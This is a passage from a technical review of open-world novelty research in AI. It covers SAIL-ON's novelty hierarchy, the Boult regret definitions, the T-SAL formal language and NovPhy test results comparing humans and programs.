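In return, the framework lacks much of what made the older theories useful to engineers. It defines when a state is novel but gives the agent no method for detecting one. It also has no objective to minimize during training. Boult and colleagues accept that nobody can know the risk of an unknown state until it becomes known, so they assign regret afterward. By contrast, a designer can reduce open-space risk before anything unknown arrives, because it depends only on the classifier, the training data and a choice of what counts as far away.

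The framework also offers no guarantee. According to the 2019 survey, open-set algorithms have provable bounds on the risk from unknown classes, but they are insufficient for deep networks. A bound on open-space risk also wouldn't cover a new species whose image falls among those of a known species, because that region isn't open space.

### Restating novelty in terms of information

Some of the same researchers have since tried to define novelty with more mathematical rigor. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) replaces the separate spaces for world, observations and agent with one general structure: a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. A modeler can use as many copies of this structure as needed and connect them with functions.

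A state is novel if it lies outside the set of known states at that moment. If the known set contains every state within the threshold of some past state, this matches the 2021 definition. The merger is looser than this suggests, because a mathematical measure assigns a size to one set, and the sizes of separate sets add up, while the 2021 dissimilarity functions compare two states and need not add up.

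The paper then moves from known states to known hypotheses about what is producing the observations. A predictor either verifies one of its hypotheses or finds something novel by falsifying them all. Suppose the only known strings are 000 and 011. If the first symbol is 1, that one observation rules out both. The string 010 takes three observations, because the second symbol rules out 000 and only the third rules out 011. The number of observations required is the sample complexity.

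With random processes, certainty is impossible in finite time, so the paper uses typical sets. A sequence is typical of a hypothesis if its probability is close to what the hypothesis predicts for a sequence of that length. For example, if a coin should land heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, so a detector that flags only improbable sequences would miss it. But a normal run has about ten tails. Surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of a sequence's probability, averages about 47 bits for 100 tosses but is only 15 bits for 100 heads. That sequence is evidence against the hypothesis because it is too probable to be typical.

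This test fails for a fair coin because every sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, so even 100 heads counts as typical. The paper also compares observed frequencies with predicted ones, which would flag 100 heads, but it wrongly treats the two tests as equivalent.

The paper's main theorem on novelty covers a finite set of hypotheses and a process that is stationary and ergodic, meaning its statistics stay constant and one long run reveals them. When no known hypothesis is correct, the number of observations until the predictor rejects them all has a finite average, and this average and similar quantities determine its whole probability distribution. An evaluator who knows the true process can calculate this distribution, while the predictor can only estimate it. The calculation would help SAIL-ON's evaluators judge how soon an agent could reasonably have raised an alarm. But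 a SAIL-ON trial is not stationary, so the theorem would apply only to observations after the switch to novelty, and the agent doesn't know when the switch happens.

The analysis also focuses on predictors whose outputs do not affect what they observe, which leaves out action and regret. Prijatelj and colleagues say their theory covers identifying novelty but not learning a new hypothesis afterwards. So it has no counterpart to the learning step that Bendale and Boult added in 2015.

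No guarantee yet covers the whole process. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025) explains that classical guarantees assume a fixed source of data and a fixed set of hypotheses, and that new classes break both assumptions. It lists as open problems how to define risk when the environment keeps changing and how guarantees evolve as a system keeps learning.

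Wang also proposes a bound on error in an open world, but doesn't prove it. The bound adds the error on known data, a term for how much information the system retains about its known inputs, and a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the unknown data's distribution departs from that of the known data. This divergence is infinite whenever unknown data can fall where the known distribution gives zero probability, so even if proved, the bound would place no limit on error in the clearest cases of novelty.

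## The novelty hierarchy, from new objects to changed goals and events

The Novelty Working Group's hierarchy sorts novelties by which part of the world changes, so an evaluator can classify a change without knowing anything about the agent. SAIL-ON also used the hierarchy to schedule its testing. Each of its three main evaluations added more kinds of novelty, and by the end every agent had to handle all eight.

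### How the list changed

The program began with nine kinds of novelty, which DARPA presented at a briefing for applicants on 5 March 2019. Langley lists them as object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Ten days later, DARPA published a numbered prototype of the hierarchy in its solicitation. DARPA acknowledged that the list might lack whole dimensions, such as whether a novelty is local or global and how often it occurs, and required the evaluation teams to deliver a revised hierarchy every six months.

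By 2022 the hierarchy had eight levels, which Doctor and colleagues list as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The 2019 list had separate levels for classes, attributes and representations. In the 2022 list, every level covers new classes, attributes or representations of something, so these became ways in which any part of the world can be new. The 2022 list also added a level for other agents, which the 2019 list did not name.

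"Environment" later replaced "rules". A rule constrained every entity. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022), a talk on the program's military application, gives the example of a delay before anyone's order to fire takes effect. "Environment" covers anything that does not belong to a specific entity, including wind that blows in only part of the space, which would not have counted as a rule.

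The two versions overlapped. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a list from about January 2022 that already uses "environments", but the military talk in October 2022 and *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) still use "rules". One table in the talk includes both, with "environment" in place of events.

### The final eight kinds

Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess. Each kind covers new classes, attributes or representations of what the third column describes.

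| Group | Kind | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | things without a will of their own | The board has more columns. |
| Single entities | Agents | things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy. |
| Single entities | Actions | how external agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move. |
| Multiple entities | Relations | static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions. |
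| Multiple entities | Interactions | dynamic behavior that affects several entities | A piece that captures another is also removed. |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | elements independent of specific entities | All pieces move forward one square every three turns. |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | what external agents are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type. |
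| Complex phenomena | Events | series of state changes that no agent directly chooses | Captured pieces return after a delay. |

According to Molineaux and colleagues, the designers meant the kinds to be mutually exclusive, but some of the chess examples could easily fit another kind. A new opening strategy is a way of behaving, which would make it an action. The forward move every three turns resembles an event because no player chooses it.

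### One chess change, classified both ways

Take the rule that a capturing piece is removed along with its victim. In the hierarchy, this is an interaction novelty.

To apply the Boult definitions, we assume that the world state includes the rules in force, while the program sees only the moves and the positions they produce. We judge novelty against the games the program played before the change. Until a player captures a piece, nothing on the board reveals the new rule, so the novelty is imperceptible. At the first capture, both pieces vanish, and the change also becomes an observation novelty. It is then unanimous if the program reports it and ignored if it does not.

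Now suppose the program makes the first capture, taking an undefended rook with its queen. This was the best move given what the program could observe, so there is no observation regret. Under the actual rules, the move gives up a queen for a rook, so world regret is high and the novelty is a nuisance. If the program repeats the mistake after seeing the result, both regrets are high.

The hierarchy's label identifies which element changed, so it stays the same throughout the game and for every program. The Boult classification depends on which programs can detect the change and whether it matters. It therefore changes as the game goes on, and a program that had already played under this rule would encounter no novelty.

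### Describing changes to an environment

Langley proposed a theory to go with such a list. It describes an environment by four elements: a setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and constraints on what can happen. Structures include physical objects and the contents of agents' memories, and constraints include natural laws and agents' goals. A novelty is a transformation of one or more of these elements, such as a reversed ocean current, a new species, the arrival of hailstorms, or a change to the rules of a race.

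Langley matched all nine original kinds to parts of this scheme. For example, new object classes and attributes change physical structures, and new capabilities change the processes by which actions take effect. He left the formal language for others to develop.

Molineaux and colleagues created the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL), based on PDDL, a family of languages for describing planning problems. T-SAL divides an environment into a domain and a scenario generator. The domain describes the environment's dynamics: the types of things in it, their properties, the actions available to agents, and the events and processes that occur without them. The scenario generator produces starting situations, often at random, and contains the formula for scoring each agent.

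R-transformations change the domain, and T-transformations change the scenario generator. For example, in a version of CartPole with movable blocks, an R-transformation could make each push use up part of a limited budget, and a T-transformation could double the blocks' starting speed. The paper defines 30 R-transformations and six T-transformations, and describes a novelty as a sequence of these transformations that turns one environment into another.

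It then gives a formal test for each of the eight kinds. The test for goals is the simplest:

hasGoalNovelty(**t**, d) ≡ there is a step t in **t** whose type is ReplacePerformanceCalculation

Here **t** is the sequence of transformations and d is the original domain. A sequence is a goal novelty if any of its steps replaces the scoring formula, for instance with one that rewards an agent for lasting as long as possible without winning or losing. This is broader than the informal definition, which mainly concerns the goals of external agents. Doubling every score would also count as a goal novelty, although it gives agents no reason to play differently.

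The test for interactions has three conditions:

1. A step adds or removes an effect of an action.
2. The property that the effect changes involves at least two entities.
3. That property matters elsewhere, for example because another action depends on it or because it affects the score.

The paper's example is a new action that lets an agent jump to a nearby cart, which changes who controls which cart. The printed formula mistakenly omits the third condition. It also mistakenly requires the action to exist in the original domain, so the new action in the paper's own example does not satisfy it.

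Whether the new chess rule passes this test depends on how the modeler records positions. Under the rule, capturing also makes the capturing piece leave its square. The change can pass if a position is a relation between a piece and a square, because that involves two entities. It fails if a position is a property of the piece alone, and it then seems to pass none of the other seven tests either, since the test for actions excludes actions that the tested agent's own type can perform.

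Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence. They report that design choices have sometimes moved a change from one category to another, and that an agent with its own description of the world may classify a change differently from a human. They also accept that "some practitioners may reasonably disagree" with their definitions, because the original list was informal.

Practitioners classified similar changes differently. In T-SAL's examples, other agents pushing with a different force is an agent novelty. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests based on the video game Angry Birds, treats a stronger push from an existing external agent as an action novelty. Pooling results across papers by novelty type could therefore mix different kinds of change.

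### Does novelty belong to the environment or to experience?

Langley treats novelty as a difference between environments, as do Molineaux and colleagues, while Boult and colleagues treat it as a difference from what an agent has already encountered. Molineaux and colleagues object that, on Boult and colleagues' view, nobody can compare two agents on the "same" novelty unless both have identical past experience. For example, if one chess program has trained on dozens of variants and another only on ordinary chess, the same altered game may be novel to the second but not to the first.

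This is a good argument for describing tests by the change to the environment. SAIL-ON's scores rely on giving an agent and a baseline the same change, and a formal description lets other researchers reproduce that change. The argument is less convincing against the Boult definitions, because evaluators could measure every agent's novelty against a common record of experience, such as a fixed set of normal games.

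Ignoring experience also causes a problem. If the program that trained on variants wins the altered game, it may have remembered the rule, whereas the program that trained only on ordinary chess would have had to work it out. A test of adaptation should distinguish these cases, but a description of the environment alone is not enough to do so.

Boult and colleagues had already objected to Langley's approach in 2021. They call it a generative theory because it defines novelties by constructing them. They argue that any such theory must be incomplete, because once it specifies the possible worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them, those worlds form a closed world by definition. Their own theory is implicit, which means it supplies functions that determine whether a given state is novel, just as the equation x² + y² = 1 determines whether a point lies on a circle without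 giving a procedure for drawing one.

A language limits which novelties can be described. For example, Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that T-SAL cannot represent what an agent is able to observe. It therefore cannot describe a robot losing its GPS signal, or the broken sensors that the military talk lists as a novelty. The Boult framework handles such cases through the perceptual operator.

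But the conclusion about closed worlds does not follow in the sense that matters to an agent, because that sense depends on what the agent's designer and training data left out. An evaluator may be able to list every possible change while the designer, on the other side of the firewall, knows none of them. An enumerable set also need not be small. All possible computer programs are enumerable, including every simulator anyone could write.

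The implicit theory represents the world state as a list of variables that somebody chose, so a change in anything missing from the list has no effect on D_w. The theory also doesn't produce test cases, which SAIL-ON needed.

The two approaches can work together. An evaluator could use transformations to create a change, then use the Boult measures to establish whether an agent can perceive it and loses anything by it. Boult and colleagues allow for this when they say that a constructive model can be consistent with their definition. But in a later talk, *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (2024), Walter Scheirer, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, still listed as an open question whether a single theory can reconcile the environmental and agent-centered views.

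### Is the order one of difficulty?

The numbering suggests that later kinds are harder. DARPA encouraged this reading in its solicitation by asking evaluation teams for "progressively more difficult novel situations" matching their hierarchy. Langley treated the order as a source of hypotheses to test. He proposed that agents would recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes, which are structures, than from changes to interactions and capabilities, which are processes. He also suggested that global changes would hurt performance more than local ones, but that agents would recover from them faster because they provide more data to learn from.

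The program later backed away from a fixed order. According to the 2022 military talk, difficulty "does not necessarily increase with each level". Molineaux and colleagues write that they keep the name "hierarchy" for historical reasons and that the levels need not be hierarchically related, although higher levels may require more sophisticated world models. In 2024, Scheirer asked whether a novelty hierarchy has any theoretical basis. Langley's scheme provides a basis for distinguishing the kinds of novelty but not for ranking them.

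NovPhy allows a rough check because it includes one novelty of each kind. Gamage and colleagues applied each novelty to five types of task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. They tested 11 programs and 47 volunteers who were not experienced players. The table shows the share of tasks passed late in a trial, using the best program for each kind of novelty.

| Kind | Change in the game | Humans | Best program |
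|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | a pig or block has a new color | 95% | 80% |
| Agents | a fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | an existing updraft becomes stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Relations | the slingshot is on the right instead of the left | 97% | 0% |
| Interactions | round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| Environment | gravity is inverted | 92% | 3% |
| Goals | the updraft pushes down instead of up | 78% | 54% |
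| Events | a storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 29% |

Success does not fall steadily down the list for either humans or programs. Humans handled the moved slingshot more easily than any other change, but no program could cope with it. Gamage and colleagues trace the failure of their adaptive programs to the aiming software supplied with the game, which those programs could not adjust. It calculated shots for the normal setup, so it did not work when the slingshot was on the other side or gravity was inverted. The program that fired at random was the most successful under inverted gravity.

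The results fit Langley's first hypothesis only loosely. Both humans and programs did better with the new color than with magnetism or the stronger updraft. But a new color hardly affects how to play, and humans had the most trouble when the task required very accurate shots. The study tested only one example of each kind of novelty, so it cannot show whether the kind or the particular example caused the difficulty.

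The human lead was larger than it appears in the table. Humans had four altered tasks per trial and the programs had 40, so the two programs that beat them on magnetism needed far more practice. The researchers also told the learning programs when the change occurred. Humans had to notice for themselves, and did so correctly in 96 percent of trials, usually on the first altered task.

These results, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2024, are no guide to current systems.

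### What the program found

Holder and colleagues report that SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. No set of variables determined it, and it depended heavily on the agent's abilities. For example, the NovPhy slingshot was difficult for the programs because of one piece of software. Doctor and colleagues had tried to separate these influences by dividing complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an agent acts, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent and its task.

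Narrower predictions may still be possible. Pinto, Xue and colleagues propose a method that uses qualitative reasoning about physics to quantify how hard a novelty is to detect. The method applies only to physical domains, and a novelty that is easy to detect may be hard to adapt to.

The program's other finding is more damaging to the hierarchy's practical value. According to Holder and colleagues, the design teams' methods for characterizing novelty did not significantly improve their agents' ability to adapt. Accurate detection was not essential either, because the change did not affect how some agents worked. Langley had expected that an agent would need to diagnose which part of its knowledge was faulty before repairing it.

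Holder and colleagues give no figures for this finding and do not explain it. One likely reason is that the eight labels are too coarse to guide a repair. A chess program could correctly report "interaction" without identifying that its queen will disappear when it captures a rook. A more specific diagnosis could therefore still help.

Scheirer still considers characterization necessary, but for a different purpose. He wants it to separate nuisance novelty from novelty that an agent must deal with, which he says requires calculating regret. The hierarchy cannot provide that calculation, because its "object" category includes both a repainted block and a wider chessboard.
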